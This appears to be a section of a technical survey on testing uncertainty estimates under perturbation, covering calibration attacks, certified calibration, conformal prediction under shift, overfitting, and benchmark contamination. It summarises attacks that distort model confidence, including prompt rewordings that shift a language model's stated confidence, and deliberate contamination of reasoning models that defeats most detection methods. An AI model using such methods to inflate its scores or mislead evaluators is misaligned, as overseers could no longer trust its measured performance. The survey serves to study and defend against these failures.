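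Detavernier and De Bock also took a weighted average of the two rankings, choosing the weight on the training data. Combining local robustness with an uncertainty measure beat either alone on four datasets with naive Bayes and on two with forests. On many of the other datasets, one of the rankings received a weight of zero. They did not test neural networks or images, leaving both for future work.

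### Circular validation

Validating a perturbation-based uncertainty estimate on the same runs that produced it almost guarantees success. *ClaudesLens* computes both entropy and accuracy from the same noisy runs. If 20 runs split 14 to 6 between two answers, at most 14 can be right, so higher entropy tends to go with lower accuracy automatically.

Suppose a model's answers to clean images are right 90% of the time, whether or not the noisy copies agree. Entropy then reveals nothing about its mistakes. Assume also that 70% of the noisy runs repeat the clean answer whenever the copies disagree:

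| | Copies all agree | Copies split 14 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the clean prediction | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the noisy runs | 90% | at most 66% |

The 66% is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, which assumes that the minority is right whenever the clean answer is wrong. Entropy and accuracy are strongly linked in the noisy runs, but that link is useless to someone who relies on the clean prediction.

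Mi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the variance with the error of the unperturbed model. For distance estimates, the correlation between variance and error across pixels was 0.29 with noise in the activations and 0.13 with Monte Carlo dropout. However, they report each method at its best setting, and noise had more chances to do well by luck because they could choose from many noise levels and positions. Monte Carlo dropout had only one possible position because they couldn't retrain the model.

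Tuning the noise level on one set of labelled data and testing it on another removes that advantage. Pitas and Arbel did this with 1,000 images for tuning and 9,000 for testing. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026), a paper on statistical hypothesis tests, similarly requires researchers to declare the set of perturbations as part of the analysis instead of tuning it afterwards.

Even on separate data, a fair test includes kinds of perturbation that weren't used to produce the estimate. An estimate based on Gaussian noise may detect errors on noisy photographs but miss them in fog or on images from a new scanner. Where the model provides its ordinary confidence, a fair test also checks whether the extra runs improve on it.

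## What changes when the perturbation is deliberate, and what can be guaranteed?

The perturbations so far imitate accidental changes, such as noise in a photograph, that aren't chosen to target a particular model. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change designed to make a particular model fail, and it is usually too small for people to notice. Tests with random corruptions are of little use for estimating how much damage such a change can do.

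A simplified classifier shows why. Suppose its lead of cat over dog is a weighted sum of the image's $d$ pixel values, $w \cdot x$, and someone makes a change of total length $\varepsilon$ to the image. In the most harmful direction, this moves the lead by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert$. In a random direction, it typically moves the lead by only

$$\frac{\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, a perturbation in the worst direction changes the output about 388 times as much as a typical random one of the same size. Real networks behave much like weighted sums over very small distances. Even thousands of noisy copies of the photograph would practically never include a perturbation close to the worst direction.

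### Attacks that leave the answers alone

An attacker can also target a model's confidence without changing any of its answers, and a tester who monitors only accuracy would notice nothing. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, work out how bad this could get. With $K$ classes, the confidence in a chosen answer can't fall below $1/K$. In the worst case, all right answers have that confidence and all wrong ones have 100%. If the accuracy is $a$, then

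$$\text{ECE} = a\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-a) \cdot 1 = 1 - \frac{a}{K}.$$

For a model with 100 classes and 88% accuracy, the ECE could therefore reach 99 points without the accuracy changing at all.

Real attacks get more than halfway there. On CIFAR-100, one attack raised the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 5 to 61 points and lowered its mean confidence from 92% to 50%, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. Attacks that only increased confidence brought the ECE to 12 points, because a model that is right 88% of the time can't be more than 12 points overconfident on average. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on ImageNet that raised the ECE of another ResNet-50 from 3.7 to 47.2 points without changing any predicted class.

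Attacks can also destroy discrimination. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, measured this by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. A very weak attack on their ImageNet classifier raised the area from 69.9 to 86.1 (in thousandths), and an attack a hundred times stronger raised it to 555.4. Accuracy stayed at 76.01% under both attacks.

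For a model with this accuracy, the area would be about 31 if every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, 240 if confidence were random, and 582 if every wrong answer had higher confidence than every right one. The strongest attack therefore almost completely reversed the ranking, so anyone who accepted only the most confident answers would have accepted mostly wrong ones.

Defences help only in part. In tests by Emde and colleagues, *adversarial training*, which trains a model on attacked examples, limited the damage. At the same attack strength, the ECE rose to at most 13.5 points, though it was already 9.0 before the attack. Galil and El-Yaniv's figures are more mixed than their conclusion that adversarial training brings no significant gain. At medium strength, the area under the curve was 145 with adversarial training and 292 without it, while at the highest strength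 both were above 550. An ensemble of ten networks showed a similar pattern, with areas of 134 at medium strength and 511 at the highest, compared with 269 and 555 for a single network.

Temperature scaling gave almost no protection against attack in the study by Obadinma and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the scaled ResNet had an ECE of 3 points on clean images and 64 under attack, slightly worse than without scaling. Temperature scaling divides all raw scores by one number, so it can't raise confidence in right answers while lowering it in wrong ones.

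The best defence for that network was a new method that raises low confidences, on the assumption that attacks on an accurate model mostly lower them. It still left an ECE of 22 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.5 on an easier set of object photographs. The method would probably do harm on foggy or blurred images, where low confidence is often justified. Detecting the attacks is also hard. One detector that detected ordinary attacks perfectly on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.75 for five of the six attacks on confidence, and 0.94 for the sixth.

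Language models have a similar weakness. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found that small changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning can distort the model's stated confidence and often change its answer. They also found that common defences are largely ineffective.

### Certified calibration

A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. A *certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a given size can do more than a stated amount of damage.

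Emde and colleagues start from *smoothing*, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. The combined output can't change abruptly when the image changes slightly. For each image, this gives a radius within which the answer stays the same, as well as a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$ on the confidence under any perturbation of length up to $R$.

The *certified Brier score* is the worst Brier score that these limits allow. An attacker would push the confidence of every right answer down to its lower limit and that of every wrong answer up to its upper limit, so

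$$\text{CBS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ c_n (1 - l_n)^2 + (1 - c_n)\, u_n^2 \right],$$

where $c_n$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 80% confidence normally adds 0.04 to the sum. If an attacker could lower its confidence to 60%, it would add 0.16.

The *certified calibration error* is the largest ECE that perturbations of length up to $R$ could produce on the test set. It has no such simple formula, because errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose a test set contains one right answer, whose confidence can lie anywhere from 62% to 82%, and one wrong answer, whose confidence can lie anywhere from 58% to 68%. The Brier score is worst when the right answer has 62% confidence and the wrong one has 68%. With bins 10 points wide, both answers fall into the same bin, which has an accuracy of 50% and a mean confidence of 65%, so the ECE is 15 points. If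 the attacker moves the right answer to 71% instead, the answers fall into different bins, their errors no longer cancel out, and the ECE is (29 + 68)/2 = 48.5 points.

Finding the worst case means searching over all ways to distribute the answers among the bins. The researchers do this numerically, and the search can miss the worst case, so the published values of the certified calibration error are approximations rather than strict guarantees, unlike the certified Brier score.

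The table shows results for CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model is guaranteed to classify correctly under any perturbation of a given size. The last column gives the better result from two methods that train the network on attacks against its calibration.

| Radius $R$ | Certified accuracy | Certified calibration error, adversarial training | Certified calibration error, calibration attacks in training |
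|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 27.8 points | 27.1 points |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 49.3 points | 41.3 points |
| 1.0 | 35–38% | 56.4 points | 47.1 points |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of length 1.0 spread evenly changes each value by 0.018, or less than 5 of the 255 brightness levels. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the brightness range has a length of about 2.8, well above the largest radius in the table. The certificates therefore don't cover much of the damage in ordinary corruption tests.

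Certification also takes a lot of computation, since the researchers ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image. More smoothing noise gives better guarantees at large radii but worse performance at small ones. The bounds cover only images whose answer is certified at that radius, and they apply to the test set, not to new images. Because smoothing relies on random samples, the certificates also have a chance of error, which the researchers set at 0.1%.

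### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee that costs almost no extra computing. Instead of bounding the calibration error, it replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
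2. Give each example a score that is high when the model did badly, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the true class.
3. Choose the share $\alpha$ of misses to allow, and sort the scores. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new input, compute the score each class would get if it were the true one, and put every class with a score of at most $\hat{q}$ into the prediction set.

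With 99 examples and $\alpha$ = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85. A class then needs a probability of at least 15% to enter the set, so the classifier that gave cat 67%, dog 24% and fox 9% would return {cat, dog}.

The guarantee is that a new example with input $X$ and true class $Y$ satisfies

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(X)$ is the prediction set. It requires the calibration examples and the new one to be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling their order would not change how probable the data are. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the 99 calibration scores and itself. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case the set contains the true class.

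The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a bad model needs large sets to reach the same coverage. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) applied a 90% threshold to ImageNet. In one run, coverage averaged about 90% over 300 classes but was 66% for the worst class.

### Coverage under corruption

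Exchangeability fails if the calibration images are clean and the test images are corrupted. Octadion and colleagues set the threshold on clean photographs, where coverage was 90% and the prediction sets averaged 1.2 classes. They tested it on 15 types of corruption at severities 3 and 5. Coverage fell below 90% in all 30 conditions, and to 5.3% under the strongest contrast corruption.

| Corruption | Coverage | Average set size | Empty sets | Non-empty sets without the right class |
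|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, severity 3 | 84% | 1.35 | 6% | 10% |
| Fog, severity 3 | 63% | 1.35 | 14% | 23% |
| Fog, severity 5 | 36% | 1.16 | 26% | 38% |
| Elastic distortion, severity 5 | 26% | 1.42 | 16% | 57% |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 5% | 0.32 | 76% | 19% |

The average set size is small here partly because some sets are empty, so it is a less reliable sign of confidence than usual. In one run, a class needed a probability of only about 3.4% to enter the set, so an empty set means that none of the 1,000 classes reached even that and the model was extremely unsure. A system that treats empty sets as a warning would catch most of the failures under the contrast corruption. Elastic distortion has higher coverage but is more dangerous in this respect, because more than half of the images get a set that looks normal but lacks the right class.

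### Restoring coverage, and the price in set size

Reweighting the calibration scores can restore the guarantee when only the mix of inputs changes, but it doesn't help with corruption. If developers know what the perturbation will be, they can apply it to the calibration examples too.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies this approach for deliberate attacks. The usual guarantee holds again if the calibration and test images undergo the same attack at the same strength. If the strengths differ, coverage stays within a tolerance band over a limited range of test strengths, as long as the perturbations are small and the model's probabilities change smoothly.

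The table gives their results for a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, with a target of 90%. Strength is the largest change to any pixel value, measured in brightness levels out of 255. The calibration attack always had strength 8.

| Attack strength in training | Coverage, test strength 2 | Coverage, test strength 8 | Coverage, test strength 14 | Set size, test strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93% | 89% | 85% | 8.0 |
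| 4 | 94% | 91% | 86% | 4.4 |
| 8 | 91% | 91% | 90% | 2.7 |
| 12 | 71% | 90% | 92% | 1.1 |

Without adversarial training, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for test strengths from 4 to 10, but the prediction sets contained eight of the ten classes. Such sets are nearly useless, since picking nine classes at random would give 90% coverage. On CIFAR-100, the sets contained about 70 of the 100 classes.

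Adversarial training made the sets much smaller. The last row looks best at strength 8, but its coverage fell to 71% under the weakest attack, although in theory coverage should be higher under weaker attacks. This may be because the researchers used the same single-step attack for training, calibration and testing. A network can learn to exploit the traces such an attack leaves, and a weaker attack would leave fainter traces. Good coverage in this test is therefore not evidence of good coverage under other attacks.

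Developers often have new inputs but no labels for them. *Pseudo-calibration* uses the model's own predictions as the missing labels. This makes the threshold too strict, because the predicted class always has the best score. With the score that Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, the sets contain at most one class (barring ties), so coverage can't exceed the model's accuracy. They prove that

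$$\text{coverage} \geq 1 - \alpha - \ell - L\rho.$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's average loss on the original data, scaled from 0 to 1, and $\rho$ measures how far the inputs of each class have moved on average. $L$ is the limit on how quickly the true class's lead in raw score can change as the input moves. With a target of 80%, a loss of 0.10 and $L\rho$ = 0.15, the guarantee is only 55%, and for a large shift it can fall to zero. The guarantee assumes that the classes are as common as before, that the inputs within each class have moved by no more than a fixed distance, and that the lead changes smoothly.

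To loosen the threshold, the researchers replace the predicted label with a random one wherever the model is unsure. They prove that coverage is never lower than with the predictions alone. The table shows coverage on noisy images against a target of 80%, with average set size in brackets.

| How the threshold was set | CIFAR-10, medium noise | CIFAR-100, weak noise | MNIST, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
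| Labelled original images | 52% (0.9) | 75% (4.5) | 24% (0.4) |
| New images, predicted labels | 49% (0.8) | 42% (0.8) | 33% (0.8) |
| New images, random labels where unsure | 91% (3.8) | 93% (15.2) | 53% (2.3) |
| New images, true labels | 80% (2.3) | 80% (5.8) | 80% (5.5) |

Using the predictions alone was worse than doing nothing on CIFAR-100. Random labels overshot the coverage target on the two photograph datasets, and the prediction sets for CIFAR-100 were more than twice as large as necessary. Coverage remained far too low on heavily perturbed digits. Without labels, a developer can't tell which of these cases applies.

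For language models, a tester can generate the perturbations when the question arrives. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) rewords each multiple-choice question several times, scores each version with a probe on the model's hidden states, and averages the scores. The guarantee still holds if users reword only the test questions, provided that paraphrasing a paraphrase produces the same wordings, with the same probabilities, as paraphrasing the original. The averaged score then has the same distribution whichever wording the user chose.

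Real paraphrasing tools probably meet this condition only approximately, because a second rewording may drift further from the original. Xin and colleagues also derive a limit on how much coverage can change when the condition doesn't hold exactly.

They calibrated on original questions and tested on reworded ones, with a target of 90%. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over five datasets with six answer options per question. The last column gives the average number of options that entered or left the set when a question was reworded.

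| Source of the scores | Coverage | Set size | Options changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities, one wording | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Model's own probabilities, average of six wordings | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Probe, one wording | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Probe, average of six wordings | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Rewording harmed coverage far less than image corruption did. Even with the model's own probabilities and a single wording, average coverage stayed above the target. The probe accounts for almost all of the reduction in set size, while averaging over wordings mainly makes the sets more consistent. Averaging the model's own probabilities, however, lowered coverage and made the sets less consistent.

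Unlike the repairs for images, this one makes the sets smaller, but it requires labelled training questions, several extra runs per question and, for the main version, access to the hidden states. The probe also benefited from training on questions from the same dataset as the test. Stacey and colleagues found that probes can stop outperforming token probabilities on unfamiliar questions. Questions from a new source would also break exchangeability, so the threshold would need new calibration data.

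## How does overfitting distort the results?

Overfitting can make results in a perturbation test look better than the model's performance on new inputs. A probe can fit one source of questions too closely, and a network can overfit its training examples. A temperature may suit only clean images, a training method may resemble the benchmark's corruptions, and a language model may have seen the test questions before.

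### Confidence that keeps rising during training

Classifiers usually train by lowering the log loss on their training examples. Suppose a network already gets all of these examples right. Doubling its raw scores changes none of its answers, but it moves every confidence closer to 100% and so lowers the training loss. Training therefore keeps raising confidence even after the network has learned to classify every training example correctly. The extra confidence is unjustified on new examples, where the network still makes mistakes.

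For a two-class network that is right with frequency $a$ and gives every answer the confidence $c$, the log loss on new examples is

$$-a \ln c - (1-a) \ln(1-c).$$

A two-class classifier with 90% accuracy and 90% confidence in every prediction has an average log loss of 0.33. If further training raises accuracy to 92% and confidence to 99%, the loss rises to 0.38, so the network's probabilities are worse even though it answers more questions correctly.

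Guo and colleagues found that, late in training, a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 had worsening log loss on test images while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They also found that increasing weight decay, which discourages large weights, kept improving calibration well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy.

A developer can check for this kind of overfitting by tracking the log loss on held-out data with and without a fitted temperature. Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) did this in *Small Data, Big Decisions* for a 101-layer network trained on parts of ImageNet, some small enough for the network to memorise. The log loss without the temperature rose sharply on new images, but the error rate and the log loss with the temperature stayed roughly level, so most of the increase came from overconfidence. If the log loss with the temperature had risen too, the network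 would have become worse at telling the classes apart, which a temperature can't correct.

Overfitting can distort comparisons of training methods on corrupted images. One method may have a higher log loss only because its network trained for longer. As a diagnostic, testers can fit a separate temperature to each network on the labelled corrupted images. If the difference in log loss disappears, the networks' different confidence levels caused it.

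### When to stop training

Developers often limit overfitting by *early stopping*. After each *epoch*, or full pass through the training data, they measure the log loss on held-out examples called the validation set, and they keep the version of the network with the lowest loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule is a compromise between two kinds of error.

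Write $\text{Risk}(f)$ for the expected loss of a model $f$ under a proper scoring rule, and let $g$ be any function that converts the model's probabilities into new ones. Then

$$\text{Risk}(f) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(f) - \min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f)}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f)}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

*Calibration error* is the part of the loss that the best possible correction would remove. *Refinement error* is the part that would remain. It is low when the predictions contain a lot of information about the right answer, even if the probabilities are too high or too low. For the Brier score, refinement error equals the uncertainty term minus the resolution term. The 1,000 invented predictions used earlier to explain ECE have a refinement error of 0.1824 − 0.0154 = 0.167 and a calibration error of 0.004.

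The two errors usually reach their minimum at different epochs, as in this invented example:

| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Validation log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Ordinary early stopping selects the network from epoch 100. If temperature scaling then removes all of its calibration error, its loss falls to 0.29. The network from epoch 200 has a higher loss before temperature scaling, but the same correction would reduce that loss to 0.26.

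Berta and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a temperature after every epoch and keeping the network with the lowest validation loss after that correction. This works because temperature scaling never gives two different predictions the same value, so it loses no information and leaves refinement unchanged.

They also analyse a simple model in which the two errors separate. The data form two equally common, bell-shaped clouds, and a linear classifier must tell them apart. Its *expertise* $e$ depends only on the direction of its weights, and its *confidence level* $b$ depends on their size. The error rate is $\Phi(-e/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and refinement also depends only on $e$. The classifier is calibrated when $b = e$, but training does not force them to be equal. If training raises $e$ from 2 to 2.2 and $b$ from 2 to 5, the error rate falls from 16%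 to 14% while the classifier becomes badly overconfident. Dividing its raw scores by 5/2.2 ≈ 2.3 makes it calibrated again.

In the main image experiments, the researchers trained two networks ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs. Temperature scaling after ordinary early stopping clearly lowered the log loss on test images, and the new stopping rule lowered it further. Choosing the epoch with the best validation accuracy gave less consistent results. They also tested two kinds of neural network and a decision-tree method on 196 tabular datasets. The new rule helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results for small or easy datasets were noisy.

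These gains are for test data from the same source as the training data. The new rule could have a drawback on corrupted inputs, because it tends to select a network that is more overconfident before correction and so relies more on a temperature fitted to clean data. Testers should therefore compare both stopping rules on perturbed inputs before choosing one.

An ensemble can benefit from training for longer than is best for its individual networks. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025), longer training improved the ensembles even where it made individual networks less accurate and worse calibrated, so deciding when to stop by evaluating each network separately would have ended training too early.

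*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) describes a way to separate the two goals during training. An encoder first learns to represent the classes distinctly. The researchers then freeze it and train a linear classifier on its output, using a loss that includes a penalty for miscalibration.

### A correction that suits only clean data

A temperature fitted on clean images often leaves a model overconfident on corrupted ones. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, propose perturbing the validation images before fitting the correction:

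1. Find ten strengths of Gaussian noise that lower the network's accuracy in equal steps, from its clean level to chance.
2. Add noise of a randomly chosen strength to each validation image.
3. Fit the usual correction on these images and their original labels.

The tests covered 11 networks, using either shifted, rotated and stretched CIFAR-10 images or ImageNet images with the corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich. The table shows the average ECE, in percentage points, for six of the networks. Isotonic regression fits a curve instead of a single temperature.

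| Network and data | No correction | Temperature, clean | Temperature, perturbed | Isotonic, clean | Isotonic, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 17.6 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 13.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 9.2 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 13.2 | 4.9 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 5.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
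| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 6.3 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 18.1 | 4.6 |

Perturbing the validation images lowered the ECE in 51 of 55 combinations of network and method, across the study's five correction methods. Isotonic regression improved for every network. Temperature scaling was less reliable, and even with perturbed images it was worse than no correction for two of the seven ImageNet networks.

The averages obscure poor calibration on clean images. Tomani and colleagues pooled images of all perturbation strengths before computing the ECE for each perturbation, so underconfidence on mild images could cancel overconfidence on severe ones. In their separate ImageNet results for each strength, temperature scaling fitted on perturbed images left clean images about as badly calibrated as no correction at all. Isotonic regression avoided this, probably because it fits a curve that can treat high and low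 confidences differently, unlike a single temperature. Isotonic regression can change some of the model's answers, but accuracy hardly changed.

Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the method can be only as good as the match between the chosen perturbations and the later shift. Some of the test corruptions, such as shot noise and impulse noise, are similar to the Gaussian noise used for fitting. But the method also helped on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from unusual angles and against new backgrounds, so its benefit isn't limited to noise. It might help less with unfamiliar breeds of animal, where networks tend to be more overconfident.

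A developer can check how much a correction depends on the chosen perturbations by fitting it on some types, such as noise and blur, and testing it on another, such as fog. Computing the signed calibration gap at each severity, and on clean images, would also reveal calibration errors that are hidden when the results are pooled.

### Training that resembles the test

*Data augmentation*, or training a network on randomly altered copies of its images, is a common way to make networks more robust. Researchers usually leave the exact corruptions used in the test out of training. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows that this isn't enough to prevent overfitting to the test. Networks trained on overlaid, shifted copies of pictures, which look blurred, did much better on motion blur than networks trained on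 clean pictures, although they had never trained on motion blur itself.

To measure such similarity, the researchers ran original and altered images through a network and recorded the average change $f(t)$ that each alteration $t$ caused in its internal representation. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a} \, \lVert f(a) - \bar{f}_c \rVert,$$

where $\bar{f}_c$ is the average change caused by the corruption and the minimum covers 100,000 random samples $a$ of the augmentation. The formula uses the closest sample instead of the average because a few similar training images are enough. When the researchers mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

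In one experiment, researchers trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the error rate and the distance from the augmented training images to the corrupted images was above 0.6, so networks tended to do better on corruptions that resembled their training images.

If similarity explains much of the robustness, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues programmed 30 new corruptions, selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted their strength so that a normally trained network made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. The table shows error rates for 50-layer networks.

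| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

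Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, and AugMix, which blends several differently altered copies of an image, looked equally good on ImageNet-C. However, Patch Gaussian lost almost 90% of its gain, while AugMix lost 40%. Broader methods such as AugMix probably generalise better because they are more likely to produce images that resemble any new corruption.

The new corruptions aren't simply harder. Five other networks, whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent increase in error on them, and three did better. The remaining gains depend heavily on which corruptions the new set includes. Without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the standard network's 57.4%.

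These results are for accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether improvements in calibration shrink in the same way. Its main lesson for testers is to hold out whole types of corruption that look different from those used in development. The four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for development don't work well for this, because they closely resemble the ones in the test.

Developers can't easily leave a corruption out of training when a network learns from web images, because those images already include blur and compression. *LAION-C* tested how much exposure can matter by further training a large Vision Transformer on 336,000 images with the benchmark's own six distortions. The model's average accuracy on those distortions rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images stayed above 99%, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the extra training. The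 experiment doesn't show how much of a web-trained network's ImageNet-C score comes from exposure, because deliberate training on every distortion is much more intensive than exposure to occasional blurry photographs.

### Test questions the model has seen before

Language models also train on web text that may include published test questions and their answers, a problem called *benchmark contamination*. A model that has memorised a question's wording along with its answer should score lower on a reworded version. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses this reasoning to look for inflated scores. *PaCoST* (2024) similarly compares a model's confidence on each original question with its confidence on a reworded version.

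Another approach is to change the question so that it has a different right answer. A model that repeats the old answer gets it wrong. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) sets conditions for doing this fairly in logic puzzles. The change should be small, the same principle should still solve the puzzle at about the same difficulty, and the new puzzle should have exactly one solution. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) alters mathematics problems so that the original method no longer works. This can expose models that have memorised a method and apply it where it doesn't fit, although the new problems are also harder.

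Testers can also write entirely new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on new problems modelled on GSM8k, a popular public set. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to have larger drops. The leading models of the time showed little or no sign of overfitting.

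A stable score doesn't rule out contamination, because models can learn from reworded test questions too. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), models trained on such questions matched GPT-4, a much stronger model, on three benchmarks.

Contamination, where a model has trained on test questions, is especially hard to detect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models and tried ten detection methods. Some methods worked at first but became much weaker after further training, although the inflated scores remained. When models were contaminated at the end of training, almost all the methods did little better than chance. One such model's average score rose from 60%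 to 69%. A method that compares the probability of a text with that of slightly altered versions had average AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.53 across four such models, where 0.5 is chance.

The likely reason is that the models also became more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen. Most detection methods rely on a difference between seen and unseen text, and that difference had nearly disappeared. Comparing scores on original and reworded questions has the same weakness, because training on the test questions raises both scores if it improves answers to all questions of that kind.

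### When a drop means fragility

A drop in score after rewording doesn't prove memorisation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under a share $q$ of all reasonable wordings. If the original wording is no easier than the others, rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability $q(1-q)$, and a wrong answer into a right one with the same probability, so the average score should stay the same.

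A drop in the average therefore suggests that the original wording was easier for the model. The model may have memorised that wording, but the benchmark's writers may also have edited their questions for clarity, while an automatic rewording can be clumsy or change the meaning. *PaCoST* warns that its results are meaningless if the rewording is wrong.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) measured how valid rewordings affect the accuracy of eight models on three benchmarks. Accuracy spanned 74.7 percentage points across wordings on average, and models lost right answers more often than they gained them. The changes were concentrated in particular kinds of rewording, which suggests that the models have trouble with certain forms of language. If memorisation were the only cause, any large departure from the original text would more plausibly reduce accuracy.

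To separate the two explanations, a tester can reword new questions as well, ones that the model can't have seen. These invented scores show how the comparison works:

| | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old public questions | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| New questions | 78% | 71% | 7 points |

The model can't have memorised the new questions, so their 7-point drop must come from fragility or poor rewording. Only the extra 3-point drop on the old questions suggests memorised wording. Those 3 points could be chance, because the difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 2 points, with 1,000 questions in each set and about 20% of answers changing between right and wrong.

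This comparison works only if the old and new questions are similar in type and difficulty, and the tester rewords both sets in the same way. It also cannot detect contamination that improves the answers to both wordings equally.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested the connection between exposure and robustness more directly, by counting how often passages from the test questions appeared in one model's training data. It found no link between these counts and how well the model withstood damaged text. This is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but the search covered a training collection for an earlier version of the model and could find only exact copies of 13-word passages. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that such checks can detect contamination but cannot rule it out.

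## Would the same test give the same result again?

A classifier that gets 70% of blurred photographs right today might get 68% or 73% when someone repeats the test. The size of the difference depends on what the tester repeats:

| What the tester does again | What changes | What the variation reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same model on the same inputs | Nothing the tester controls | Randomness in how the model computes and chooses its output |
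| Measures the same subject again | The photograph or sensor reading | Sensitivity to details such as angle and lighting |
| Trains the model again with another seed | The model | How far the result depends on one training run |
| Draws new test items | The questions or images | Luck in the choice of items |

In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), Chen, Lu and Simonetti of the US Food and Drug Administration define *repeatability* as the closeness of repeated measurements under the same conditions, and *reproducibility* as their closeness under different conditions chosen in advance, such as another operator or device. They note that neither check requires a confirmed diagnosis, so developers can run both cheaply before a large clinical study.

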